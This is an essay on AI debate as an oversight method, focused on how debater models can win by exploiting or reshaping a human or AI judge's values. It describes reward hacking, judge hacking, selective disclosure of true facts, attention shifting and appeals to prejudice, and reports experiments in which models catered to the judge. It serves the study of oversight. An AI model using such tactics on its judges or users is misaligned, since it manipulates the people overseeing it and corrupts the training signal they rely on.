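# Exploiting a Judge's Values and Changing Them in AI Debate

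## How AI debate works when the question turns on values

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested it as a way to train AI on tasks that people cannot assess unaided. For example, a layperson who cannot check a proof thousands of pages long may well be able to follow two experts who disagree about one line of it.

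Many questions that people would want AI debate to answer depend partly on values, so facts alone can't settle them. In these debates, a debater (an AI system that earns reward when the judge picks its side) can win by appealing to values the judge already holds, or by changing those values until they favor its side. Both can be legitimate ways to argue, but a debater can also use them to manipulate the judge. Because the judge's decision may be used to train the debaters, the harm can extend beyond a single debate.

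### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, who is told, for example, to pick whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping its opponent.

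The judge's verdict then becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) polled an AI judge eight times on each debate and rewarded each debater with its share of the votes. If the first debater won six of the eight votes, it got 0.75 and the second got 0.25. A single model played both parts and learned from both. Human judges are slower and more expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a second model that predicts human verdicts to judge most debates. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

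"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins, without anyone having gone through the beaches, the flights and the February weather. The debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong and each chose its best moves, the result is evidence about how all the other paths would have turned out.

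Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives this a formal counterpart. Write H for a judge who can check simple statements quickly and answers yes or no. The first debater can force a win on question q exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes,

that is, when there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ the opponent makes, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, that leaves the judge at yes. With perfect play, debates of this form can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially. A judge who merely checks one system's answer reaches only NP, which most theorists believe to be a much smaller class. The theorem takes for granted that H, though limited, never errs, and Irving and colleagues list that among its gaps. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues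 (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, have since begun to treat debate as a learning problem with a fallible judge, and they find cases where an adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from one.

Whether any of this works in practice depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, the hope is that each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, using as the judge a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and then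 took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar could reveal misleading pixels but could not alter any, and every image had a correct label.

### Beliefs, values and a riverside road

A factual belief is something a person takes to be true about the options and their effects. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to rank the options. Suppose a woman plans to visit her sick brother in hospital because his comfort matters to her, and she thinks the 8:10 bus will get her there before nine. A timetable can correct her belief about the bus, but it is irrelevant to whether she values her brother's comfort.

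Philosophers call the brother's comfort a final value. The bus ticket has only instrumental value, because she wants it for the visit it makes possible and would happily give it up for a lift in a friend's car. An instrumental value amounts to a final value plus a factual belief that something will help achieve it. Evidence can therefore overturn an instrumental value without changing what she ultimately cares about.

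Suppose a judge must decide whether a city should close a riverside road to cars, with one debater arguing for closure and the other against. She cares about safety on the road, the livelihoods of the shopkeepers along it, and people's freedom to move around the city as they choose. At first she wants to keep the parking spaces, but only because she thinks the shops depend on them. If the debater for closure shows her that most customers come on foot, she will stop wanting the spaces. Only her belief about the shops will have changed, though an onlooker may think her values have. Her values would change if she came to think that the shopkeepers' livelihoods matter little, and sales figures alone could not bring that about.

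In practice, people often want freedom of movement both for itself and for getting to work, and could not say how much each reason matters to them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that values are mixed up with many facts about the world, and that people draw on both when they call one outcome better than another. A verdict for closure does not, on its own, show whether the winning debater influenced the judge's values or the judge's beliefs about the facts.

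### Debating without an answer key

Even if the two debaters agree on every fact about the road, including the number of collisions, the trade the shops would lose and the length of the detour, the judge must still decide how much safety counts against livelihoods. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin flip if the judge never gets to see the coin. In the road dispute, the closest thing the judge has to a visible coin is her own ranking of what matters, and the debaters' statements can influence that ranking. The holiday example doesn't show this difficulty. It is partly a question of taste, but the judge's liking for warm places stays the same while the debaters argue about passports. If one of them had argued that a holiday ought to be bracing, facts about passports could not have settled the disagreement.

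Both debaters may also believe what they argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier experiments used questions with known answers and treated the debater on the wrong side as the liar. But lying means asserting what one believes to be false. A debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one, and the supposed advantage of truth would then disappear. In the debate over the road, both debaters may be arguing in good faith, and no known answer shows which is mistaken.

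Carro and colleagues tested four language models on 145 subjective questions, drawn mainly from collections of moral dilemmas. They first recorded which side each model favoured, then had the models debate both sides before an AI judge. All four were more persuasive on the side they had favoured, which supports an advantage for sincerity, at least with that judge. Carro and colleagues also take the result as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That reading seems generous, because a sincere debater who is wrong has the same advantage. A second AI judge, comparing single arguments by the same model, rated those against the model's favoured side as clearer and more relevant.

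The claim still partly holds. A debater who invents collision figures for the riverside road is telling a lie that the other can expose. But removing all the false statements no longer ensures that the better answer wins.

Irving and Askell propose that the better answer to a question about values is the one a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, though Irving and Askell doubt that it is well defined for actual people. Even if it is, researchers have no independent source of truth, so they cannot measure whether a debate reached that answer. Irving and Askell therefore asked social scientists to run debates with people in all the roles, starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and working up to value-laden ones. Researchers can sometimes check part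 of an answer to a value-laden question. For example, most people would agree that an applicant's name should not decide whether they get an interview, even though nobody may know whether the applicant deserves one.

The 2018 paper that proposed debate already asked whether argument could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language announcement, acknowledged that judges might believe whatever they want. Later work has mostly avoided questions about values. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, but they limited the case to questions about AI research and excluded any that involve value judgements. Even for those research questions, they had to assume that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough.

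Kenton and colleagues compared debate on mathematics problems with a baseline in which a single model presents its solution to the judge unopposed. The baseline soon showed reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit systematic errors in whatever is scoring it. The judge's approval went up while the share of correct answers went down. Under debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was somewhat higher, at about 74.7% against 72.6%. Kenton and colleagues could distinguish approval from accuracy because they had reference answers, which they used only for measurement and not for debate training. They caution that tasks involving value judgements "may behave differently", since a judge with no objective truth to rely on may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones. In the riverside road case, an experimenter who had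 only the judge's verdicts would see approval go up but have no measure of accuracy to compare it with.

### Two failures and their cost to training

The first failure is exploitation. The debater uses the judge's existing values to win a verdict that she would reject if she were fully informed and had time to reflect. Suppose the debater arguing to close the road gives an accurate account of one cyclist's death but omits that the traffic would move to a street beside a school. The judge votes to close the road because she cares about safety. The debate hasn't changed how much she cares about it, but she would have voted the other way if she had known all the relevant facts and had time to think.

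A single bad decision like this is ordinary, but using it as a training signal teaches the model to serve the judge's unexamined values. The model gets reward for finding what she responds to before she has thought, and after training it may state the matching answer directly, with no opponent to mention the school. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier for this reason. If a judge adjusts once somebody reveals a bias, the debates may end up unbiased, but if she is happy to hear the bias confirmed, they may end up more biased than she is.

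There is some evidence that models would cater to a judge's values. Before each debate in which a model could choose its side, Carro and colleagues gave it a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own stance. For instance, one model that put duty above retribution faced a judge described as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely switched when they had no description. They were not being trained at the time, and the AI judge did not take on the character described, so the experiment shows a readiness to cater to the judge but not how much this helps a model win. Experiments at Google DeepMind bear on that question. In early runs without word limits, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the AI judge's weakness for long answers. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions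 did not help, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Researchers also use that term for less crude strategies than writing long answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) applies it to exploiting people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases.

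The second failure is illegitimate value change. Suppose the debater for closure repeatedly mocks drivers until the judge sees their freedom of movement as mere selfishness, and she continues to care less about it in later cases. If she would object on learning how this happened, she does not endorse the change on reflection, though people do endorse many changes in their values. This is a problem for training because it changes the standard by which the model is judged. Asking the judge whether she is happy with the verdict will not reveal the problem, because she assesses the debate with the values it left her with.

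Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a small model to show the incentive to change a user's values. A system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy material or do nothing. At first Bob rates being shown the material at −100, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. If training adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the best policy over more than two steps is always to convert him, because the later good ratings outweigh the first bad one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term preference laundering for the gradual version, in which a system's own objectives end up encoded in what its users want.

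Because debate is zero-sum, the two debaters' rewards add up to the same total whatever the judge values, so a model that plays both sides gains nothing overall by changing her values ahead of later debates. Within one debate, though, the incentive to change them is stronger than it was with Bob. He gave a bad rating before his conversion, whereas the judge gives her only verdict at the end, after any influence has taken effect. Whether that influence extends to later debates depends on the judge. Google DeepMind's judge was a model whose parameters never changed, so nothing carried over from one debate to the next. A person who judges hundreds of debates can be changed by them, and a model that learns to predict her verdicts will learn whatever standard she held when she gave them.

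One remedy is to score everything by the values the judge had at the start. Carroll and colleagues describe a problem with this, which they call reward lock-in. In their example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. For the judge of the riverside road, fixing her opening values would remove the debaters' incentive to change them. But it would also hold her to views that a fair argument might have led her to give up, and a debater who exploits those views would win as easily as before.

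## A model of what a debater can change in a judge

The judge in the riverside road debate cares about safety, the shopkeepers' livelihoods and people's freedom of movement. Simple arithmetic, with her beliefs and values kept separate, shows what a debater would have to change in her to win.

Suppose each value has a weight, which is how much it counts for her against the others when she has all of them in view. The weights add up to 1. Suppose also that for each value she has a belief about the difference that closing the road would make, on a scale from −10 (much worse) to +10 (much better). Her leaning L is the sum, over the values, of weight times believed difference:

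L = Σ wᵢdᵢ

She votes to close the road if L is positive and to keep it open if L is negative. Decision analysts call sums like this multiattribute utility and use them to compare options that differ in several ways.

Let the weights be 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for livelihoods and 0.2 for freedom, and the believed differences +4, −6 and −5. Then

L = (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × −6) + (0.2 × −5) = 2.0 − 1.8 − 1.0 = −0.8

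and the road stays open. Safety matters most to her, but the other two values together outweigh it.

### Three ways to flip the verdict

The debater arguing for closure can try to change what she believes. If it shows her that most of the shops' customers come on foot, she may revise the harm to livelihoods from −6 to −2. Her weights stay the same, L rises to +0.4, and she votes to close the road. Any estimate above about −3.3 would have been enough.

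A debater can take this route without giving the judge an accurate picture. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a judge that responds only to information. It was a computer program that chose among three policy proposals by adding up how well each one satisfied its fixed likes and dislikes. The program lacked four of the nine relevant facts, which a persuader could reveal or withhold. It initially preferred one proposal, and with all the facts it would have preferred a second. If it learned two particular missing facts and not the other two, it chose the third, which the persuader wanted. A persuader who won had therefore exploited the program without changing its values.

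OpenAI's o3 model did very well at this task when it could see the program's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to ask about them. When people replaced the program, o3 outperformed human persuaders, and did so significantly when it could see the same information about the people it was persuading. Moore and colleagues suggest that a persuader can use rhetoric to sway people without reasoning carefully about what they know and want. People seem open to kinds of influence that a judge with fixed weights would ignore, though the comparison doesn't show whether o3 affected their beliefs, their attention or their values.

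The debater can also shift the judge's attention without changing her beliefs. Suppose it keeps returning to the cyclist's death, so that safety gets one and a half times its usual attention while she decides. Multiplying the weight of safety by 1.5 gives weights of 0.75, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16, which add up to 1. L is now +0.16, and she votes to close the road. She was already close to changing her vote, so any multiplier above 1.4 would have been enough. If she had begun with a weight of only 0.3 on safety, and the rest divided between livelihoods and freedom in the same proportion, the debater would have had to more than triple the attention on safety.

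Finally, the debater may convince her that safety deserves more weight than she gave it before, and she may still think so after the debate. If her lasting weights are 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15, L is +0.65.

| | Safety | Livelihoods | Freedom | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | +2.0 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Changed belief about the shops | +2.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| More attention to safety | +2.4 | −1.44 | −0.8 | +0.16 |
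| Lasting new weights | +2.6 | −1.2 | −0.75 | +0.65 |

Changing the judge's belief appeals to her existing values, because the debater leaves her weights as they are and alters only what follows from them. Giving her lasting new weights changes her values. Shifting her attention is harder to classify. If a value change must outlast the shift in attention, her values have not changed, because next week, with all three in view, she will again give safety a weight of 0.5. But she reached her verdict with safety at 0.6, and the debater gets the same reward whether that weight lasts ten minutes or permanently.

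It seems better to count the attention route as an appeal to existing values, because a reminder about the shops would undo a shift in the judge's attention but not a change in how much she cares about shopkeepers. The route can still be unfair, depending partly on what she was attending to beforehand. If she came to the debate straight from a meeting with angry shopkeepers, dwelling on the cyclist may only have restored the balance.

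A single speech can also affect the judge by more than one route. An account of the cyclist's death may both hold the judge's attention and teach her something about the junction where it happened, and separating the two effects takes a specially designed experiment. Some arguments fit none of the routes neatly. If the debater points out that people on foot have freedom of movement too, the judge may revise the −5 for freedom because her understanding of what the value covers has changed, even though she has learned no new fact and changed no weight.

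### Judges who rank values instead of weighing them

The weighted sum assumes that the judge trades her values off, so that enough harm to the shops can cancel any gain in safety. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, instead describes judges who only rank their values. He builds on the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that the force of an argument depends on its audience. Two people can agree that higher taxes would promote equality and lower taxes would promote enterprise, and value both, but still disagree about taxes because they rank the two values differently.

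Bench-Capon's framework consists of a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack which, and a label on each argument for the value it promotes. An audience is an ordering of the values. For a given audience, an argument defeats another that it attacks unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's.

To find what an audience accepts, we first delete the attacks that fail. We then accept every argument that has no attacker left, discard the arguments that the accepted ones defeat, and repeat until every argument has been accepted or discarded. Bench-Capon proves that this yields exactly one set of accepted arguments, provided that no loop of attacks runs entirely through arguments with the same value.

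Three arguments about the road are enough to show how it works:

- A: close the road, because cars are injuring people on it (safety).
- B: keep it open, because the shops would lose trade (livelihoods).
- C: keep it open, because drivers should be able to go where they choose (freedom).

The city can't both close the road and keep it open, so A attacks B and C, and each of them attacks A. For an audience that ranks safety first, livelihoods second and freedom third, the attacks from B and C fail because A promotes a higher value than either. A is therefore undefeated and defeats both B and C, so the city closes the road.

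A second audience ranks livelihoods first, safety second and freedom third. A's attack on B now fails, so the audience accepts B, and B defeats A. That leaves C with no attacker, so the audience accepts C too, even though it ranks freedom last, and the road stays open. Both audiences heard the same arguments and could agree on every fact. Of the six possible orderings of the three values, only the two with safety first lead to the road being closed.

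The first audience ranks the values in the same order as the judge in the weighted-sum example, who voted to keep the road open. Her two lesser values, livelihoods and freedom, could together outweigh safety. Bench-Capon's framework doesn't add values together, so those two cannot jointly outweigh safety, and it makes no difference whether the shops would lose a tenth of their trade or all of it. That seems too rigid for most decisions about roads, though it may suit a judge who thinks no amount of trade could justify a death.

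The two models also differ in what a debater would have to do. If the judge ranks her values, a small change in how much she cares about safety has no effect unless it changes the order, but swapping two neighbouring values can reverse the outcome. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, give the example of a government considering speed cameras. Suppose cameras would save lives but intrude on privacy, teaching people to drive better would cost too much, and the government puts its budget first. It then installs the cameras if it ranks life above freedom, and does nothing if it ranks freedom above life.

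Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks first, because rejecting a fact in favour of something one cares about would be wishful thinking. If the debater for keeping the road open establishes that closure would only move the traffic and the injuries to the street beside the school, that argument defeats A for all six orderings. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it and subjectively acceptable if only some do. The belief route therefore has a clear counterpart in his framework, as does lasting value change, which is a change in the ordering. A shift in attention has no counterpart, because a judge who puts safety first for ten minutes counts as a different audience.

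Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that the person being persuaded sets the ranking of values, so a persuader may have to find out what it is and set aside the arguments that convinced the persuader. Sometimes no available argument works under that ranking, and the persuader must first get the other person to accept a new one. The debater for closure faces this problem with the audience that puts livelihoods first. It must either find a fact that undermines B, such as the one about customers on foot, or change the ranking. One way to try to change a ranking is to tell a story. Bex and Bench-Capon (2014), in *Understanding narratives with argumentation*, analyse biblical parables as arguments for a particular ordering of values.

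Real speeches seldom promote only one value at a time. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human debates on 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions with AI-generated debates on the same topics. An automated annotator scored each argument for ten broad values, including security, tradition and benevolence. The AI debates often appealed to at least as many values as the human ones, but mixed more of them within a single turn. If a speech that appeals to safety, fairness and tradition convinces the judge, it is hard to tell which value persuaded her.

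### Whether the weights exist before the debate

So far the judge has arrived with her weights or ranking already settled, an assumption Bench-Capon gave up in later work. In *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2006) hold that nobody can fix the priority of their values outside a particular context, so a ranking can only come out of a debate. They describe a dialogue in which a person starts with some conclusions they want to keep and others they refuse to accept. The person answers each objection with whatever commits them least. Often that is a further argument, but sometimes they have to declare that one value outranks another and then stick to that ranking.

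A ranking formed this way will be consistent, but it may depend heavily on the person's starting position. Bench-Capon and colleagues mention a politician who knows that raising taxes would lose votes and therefore excludes every argument for doing so. A judge who merely disliked the idea of closing the road could likewise finish the debate ranking livelihoods above safety, and that ranking would seem to be the reason for her verdict even though the verdict had shaped it.

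Psychologists have stronger evidence against settled weights. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how they were asked about them. In one, which Slovic ran with Sarah Lichtenstein at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers chose between two bets. The safer one offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

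Economists suspected a flaw in the method. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible explanations that would have made the result irrelevant to economics, designed experiments to control for them, and still found the reversals. Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money at stake when they name a price, and more on the chances of winning when they choose between bets.

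Slovic also describes a road-safety experiment that bears directly on weights. About 600 people a year were dying on Israel's roads. One programme would cut that to 500 for $55 million a year, and another would cut it to 570 for $12 million. The first saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, or roughly $610,000 for each extra life. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the first. Other groups were given the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the first. Most people thus valued a life at more than $610,000 when choosing and at less than that when matching.

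Slovic and his colleagues found the same pattern across a range of problems. People give more weight to the more important consideration when they choose between options than when they balance one quantity against another. A judge who names the winner of a debate is choosing, so she may give safety more weight than she would if asked how much compensation for the shops would make closure just acceptable. The difference would not come from anything either debater said.

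On its strongest reading, this research calls the whole classification of routes into question. If the judge has no weight for safety until somebody asks, there is no existing weight of 0.5 for a debater to respect or override. Value change and shifts in attention then can't be defined as changing or distorting that weight. Even exploitation becomes unclear, since the verdict she would reach when fully informed might depend on how someone asked the question. Slovic illustrates the idea with a borrowed joke about a baseball umpire who says of his calls that "they ain't nothing till I call them". In a research collection they later edited under the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic similarly write that people may have to build their preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

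Preferences that people construct in this way may not last, either. Simon and colleagues (2008) conclude from their experiments that people construct preferences to serve the decision in front of them, and that these preferences do not bind them in later decisions. A judge who seems to have changed her values by the end of a debate may only have settled on a way of deciding it.

The evidence is weaker against the idea that people have values at all. In the road safety problem, people gave inconsistent answers about how much money a life was worth, but they already believed that fewer deaths are better. They lacked a firm rate of exchange between lives and money. The weighted sum can allow for this by giving the judge a range of weights instead of a single number. Suppose her weight for safety could settle anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, with the rest split three to two between livelihoods and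 freedom. On her opening beliefs, closure wins only if the weight is above about 0.58, so the verdict depends on where in the range the debate leaves her. Once she learns that most customers come on foot, closure wins at any weight above about 0.44. That covers the whole range, so better information can settle a verdict even when a judge's weights are vague.

Preferences can also become steadier. Slovic reports that economists eventually got rid of the reversals by having people trade bets repeatedly in a market, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This is little help for AI debate, where a judge who decides about a single road may never find out whether she decided well. Also, learning to avoid a penalty for inconsistency doesn't show that someone has discovered what they cared about all along.

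The better reply is that people can form a preference well or badly. Slovic cites a proposal he made with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein about surveys that ask the public to value wetlands or clean air. They argued that survey designers should work as architects, who help people build a defensible view, rather than as archaeologists, who expect to dig up a finished one. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that if a doctor's explanation of treatments helps to create a patient's preference, the doctor should recognise this and take care not to dominate. Slovic accepts that patients can reach quite different but equally legitimate justifications, if they have thought them through.

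A debater is a less trustworthy architect of someone's values than a doctor, because it is rewarded only when the judge sides with it. Imagine a judge who has never thought about how safety compares with livelihoods. One debater takes her through the collisions, the lost trade and the detours, and asks what she would give up to avoid each. Another describes the cyclist's death again and again until she votes. Either might leave her with a weight of 0.65 for safety. Neither would have overridden an earlier weight, since she had none, but only the first would have helped her work out how much safety should count.

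## When arguing from the judge's own values is fair

When a doctor tells a patient who loves gardening that an operation would let her kneel again, he is appealing to something she already values. If the claim is true, few people would call that unfair. The case for letting AI debaters argue this way is similar, because the decision is the judge's to make and she should base it on her own values. A debater that truthfully shows her what those values imply, without trying to change them, helps her reason about the decision and deserves any verdict it wins.

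The case for arguing from the judge's own values is attractive, but it can fail. Some of those values may be prejudices, and a debater can mislead the judge without saying anything false. The debater may also appeal to values it does not hold. An opponent can correct some of these problems during the debate, but not all of them.

### Starting from what the judge accepts

In the late seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke described a way of pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". He called it *argumentum ad hominem*, which now mostly means attacking the speaker instead of the argument. Suppose the judge in the riverside road debate supported closing another street last year, after cars had injured two people there. The debater for closure can point out that cars have injured five people on the riverside road, and ask her what makes this road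 different.

Locke thought arguing from a person's concessions was a poor way to reach the truth. He observed that showing someone is wrong does not show that the critic is right. An argument from concessions establishes only that the judge can't keep everything she believes. She could make her views consistent by closing the riverside road, but she could also decide that closing the other street was a mistake.

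That limitation matters less in a dispute about values. Nobody can look up how much safety should count against livelihoods, so a clear view of her own commitments is a large part of what the judge needs. But she can make her views consistent in two ways, and only one helps the debater arguing for closure. That debater has no reason to mention the other, and she may not notice it unless the opponent points it out.

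Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, in *The New Rhetoric*, go further than Locke and hold that all argument is relative to the audience whose agreement the speaker seeks. ICAR's *Values 1*, an entry on their theory from a French language-research laboratory, describes the agreements that must be in place before an argument can begin. Some are about what is real, such as facts and presumptions, and others are about what is preferable, such as values, their order of importance, and general rules like "the more, the better". If this is right, every debater has to appeal to values the judge already holds, because otherwise it would have nothing to argue from. An objection to a particular appeal therefore has to be about which values the debater picked or how it used them.

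However, as ICAR points out, a premise does not become true because nobody questions it. People can treat it as true for now and withdraw their agreement later. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also contrast the particular audience in front of a speaker with a universal audience, an ideal the speaker might picture as all reasonable and competent people. An appeal that would sway the judge but not a universal audience is at least suspicious, but it is hard to say more than that because, on their account, the universal audience isn't fixed either.

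Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, describes a more careful version of Locke's argument, which he calls reasoning from conjecture. In his example, someone tries to show religious believers that they can support toleration because their own doctrine can treat it as a limit that God sets on human liberty. The speaker does not claim that God sets this limit, only that the believers could say so consistently with what they already think. Rawls says the speaker must be sincere, make clear that he is not asserting the premises himself, and explain why he is arguing from them.

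A debater could follow the same rule in the dispute over the road. It could tell the judge that she seems to think trade should come first, that it takes no position on whether she is right, and that if this is her view, the figures on customers who come on foot support closing the road. She can then check two things separately: whether the debater has understood her and whether the conclusion follows. In the basic debate game she cannot interrupt to correct a misreading of her values, so it helps if the debater states its reading explicitly, so that she can reject it if it is wrong.

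### When the values are prejudices

Suppose closing the road would send traffic through a district where most residents are recent immigrants, and the judge, without realizing it, cares less about injuries to them than to other people. The debater for closure tells her that the traffic would go there and not through neighbourhoods like her own. This reassures her, and she votes to close the road. The debater has said nothing false, and its conclusion follows from the values she actually has.

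If the judge would, on reflection, be ashamed of giving less weight to the residents' injuries and vote differently, the debater has exploited her. But if her prejudice would survive having all the facts and plenty of time to think, she would stand by the verdict, so it would not count as exploitation. The mistake then is to assume that the decision was hers to make by her own values. That assumption holds for a patient choosing an operation, but not for a judge deciding for a city, because she imposes risks on people who had no say.

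Under Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, people who propose terms of cooperation must think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens. Nobody could expect the residents, as free and equal citizens, to accept a road plan that depends on counting their injuries for less. Rawls meant the criterion for constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, so it doesn't cover most road closures, but the reason behind it seems to apply wherever a judge's values decide what happens to other people.

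An opponent can sometimes use the argument from concessions against the prejudice itself. If the judge also believes that a child's safety should not depend on where the child's parents were born, the debater arguing to keep the road open can point out that this belief conflicts with her reaction to the diverted traffic. This works only if she holds some value that conflicts with the prejudice.

The opponent may not want to challenge her, because it earns reward by winning her vote, and a judge who feels accused of bigotry may vote against the accuser. It might do better to warn her that a traffic-free riverside would draw visitors from the same district. Both debaters would then be appealing to the same prejudice, and their opposing incentives would not correct it. Debate can make a biased judge more biased in this way, as Irving and Askell feared.

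If appeals to prejudice were banned, someone would have to decide what counts as one. Preferring local shopkeepers to a chain from another city might be parochial, or it might be ordinary loyalty to neighbours. It seems more promising to state the value plainly and see whether the judge still accepts it. Many people would agree that local shops deserve some extra support, but far fewer would agree that "injuries in that district count for less". A debater who relies on that second idea therefore has good reason not to say it.

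### True statements that mislead

Selective disclosure means telling the judge only true things, chosen to give a partial picture that favours one side. The weighted sum for the riverside road shows how this can win a verdict. The judge again starts with a leaning of −0.8, so she would keep the road open.

Now suppose that two facts are true and she knows neither. The city is about to open a car park behind the shops, which would reduce the harm to livelihoods from −6 to −2. The closure would also divert traffic past a school, which would reduce the gain in safety from +4 to +1. The debater for closure knows both facts and mentions only the car park. Her leaning becomes

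L = (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × −2) + (0.2 × −5) = 2.0 − 0.6 − 1.0 = +0.4

and she votes to close the road. If she had known about the school as well, the first term would have been 0.5 instead of 2.0, and her leaning would have been −1.1.

| Facts the judge knows | Safety | Livelihoods | Freedom | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +2.0 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Car park only | +2.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
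| Diverted traffic only | +0.5 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −2.3 |
| Both | +0.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

The debater has exploited her. It told her a true and relevant fact, did not change her weights, and won a verdict that she would reject if fully informed. She would have decided better knowing neither fact than knowing only about the car park. The computer program that Moore and colleagues used as a judge could be exploited in the same way, since giving it two of the four facts it lacked was enough to make it choose the wrong policy.

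Every debater has to leave things out, because the game limits how much it can say. This omission matters because it is large enough to change the verdict. Once the judge knows about the car park, she will favour closure as long as she rates the safety gain above +3.2. If the diverted traffic had reduced that gain only to +3.5, her leaning would have been +0.15, and the omission would not have changed the verdict.

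This is the fault that an opponent is best placed to repair. Any fact that moves the judge's leaning helps one of the two debaters, so one of them has a reason to reveal it. The opponent doesn't need to convince her completely. If she thinks the claim about the school has a probability p of being right, and weighs the two possibilities accordingly, her leaning is 0.4 − 1.5p. This turns negative once p is above about 0.27, so a claim that she still thinks is probably false can change her vote.

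The repair fails if the opponent has no information about the school. In training, one model often plays both sides, so any fact it hasn't learned is missing from both. The repair can also fail if the opponent runs out of room. Suppose that instead of the school there were three other drawbacks, each of which would lower the gain in safety by 0.3. Mentioning two would keep her leaning at +0.1, but mentioning all three would take it to −0.05. An opponent with room for only two would lose a debate it ought to win, even though everything it said was true and relevant.

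The order of speaking also matters, since nobody can answer a misleading fact in the last statement. Carro and colleagues ran debates in which the second debater saw the first one's statement in each round and spoke last. In five of the six pairings of models, their AI judge sided with the second debater far more often than chance would explain.

Some facts help neither side. If closing the road only at weekends would prevent most of the injuries and preserve most of the trade, the judge would surely want to know. But she has to choose between closing the road and keeping it open, and a debater has no reason to mention a third option unless doing so hurts its rival more than itself. Competition between the debaters brings out facts that bear on which of them should win, but the judge may need other facts to decide well.

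### Debaters that do not share the values

A debater assigned to argue for closing the road might persuade the judge by talking about shopkeepers it doesn't care about. In ordinary life this would seem two-faced. It is less clear whether it makes the argument unfair, because the argument is "if you care about the shops, you should close the road". Whether that is true depends on the shops, and the judge can check it without knowing the debater's motives.

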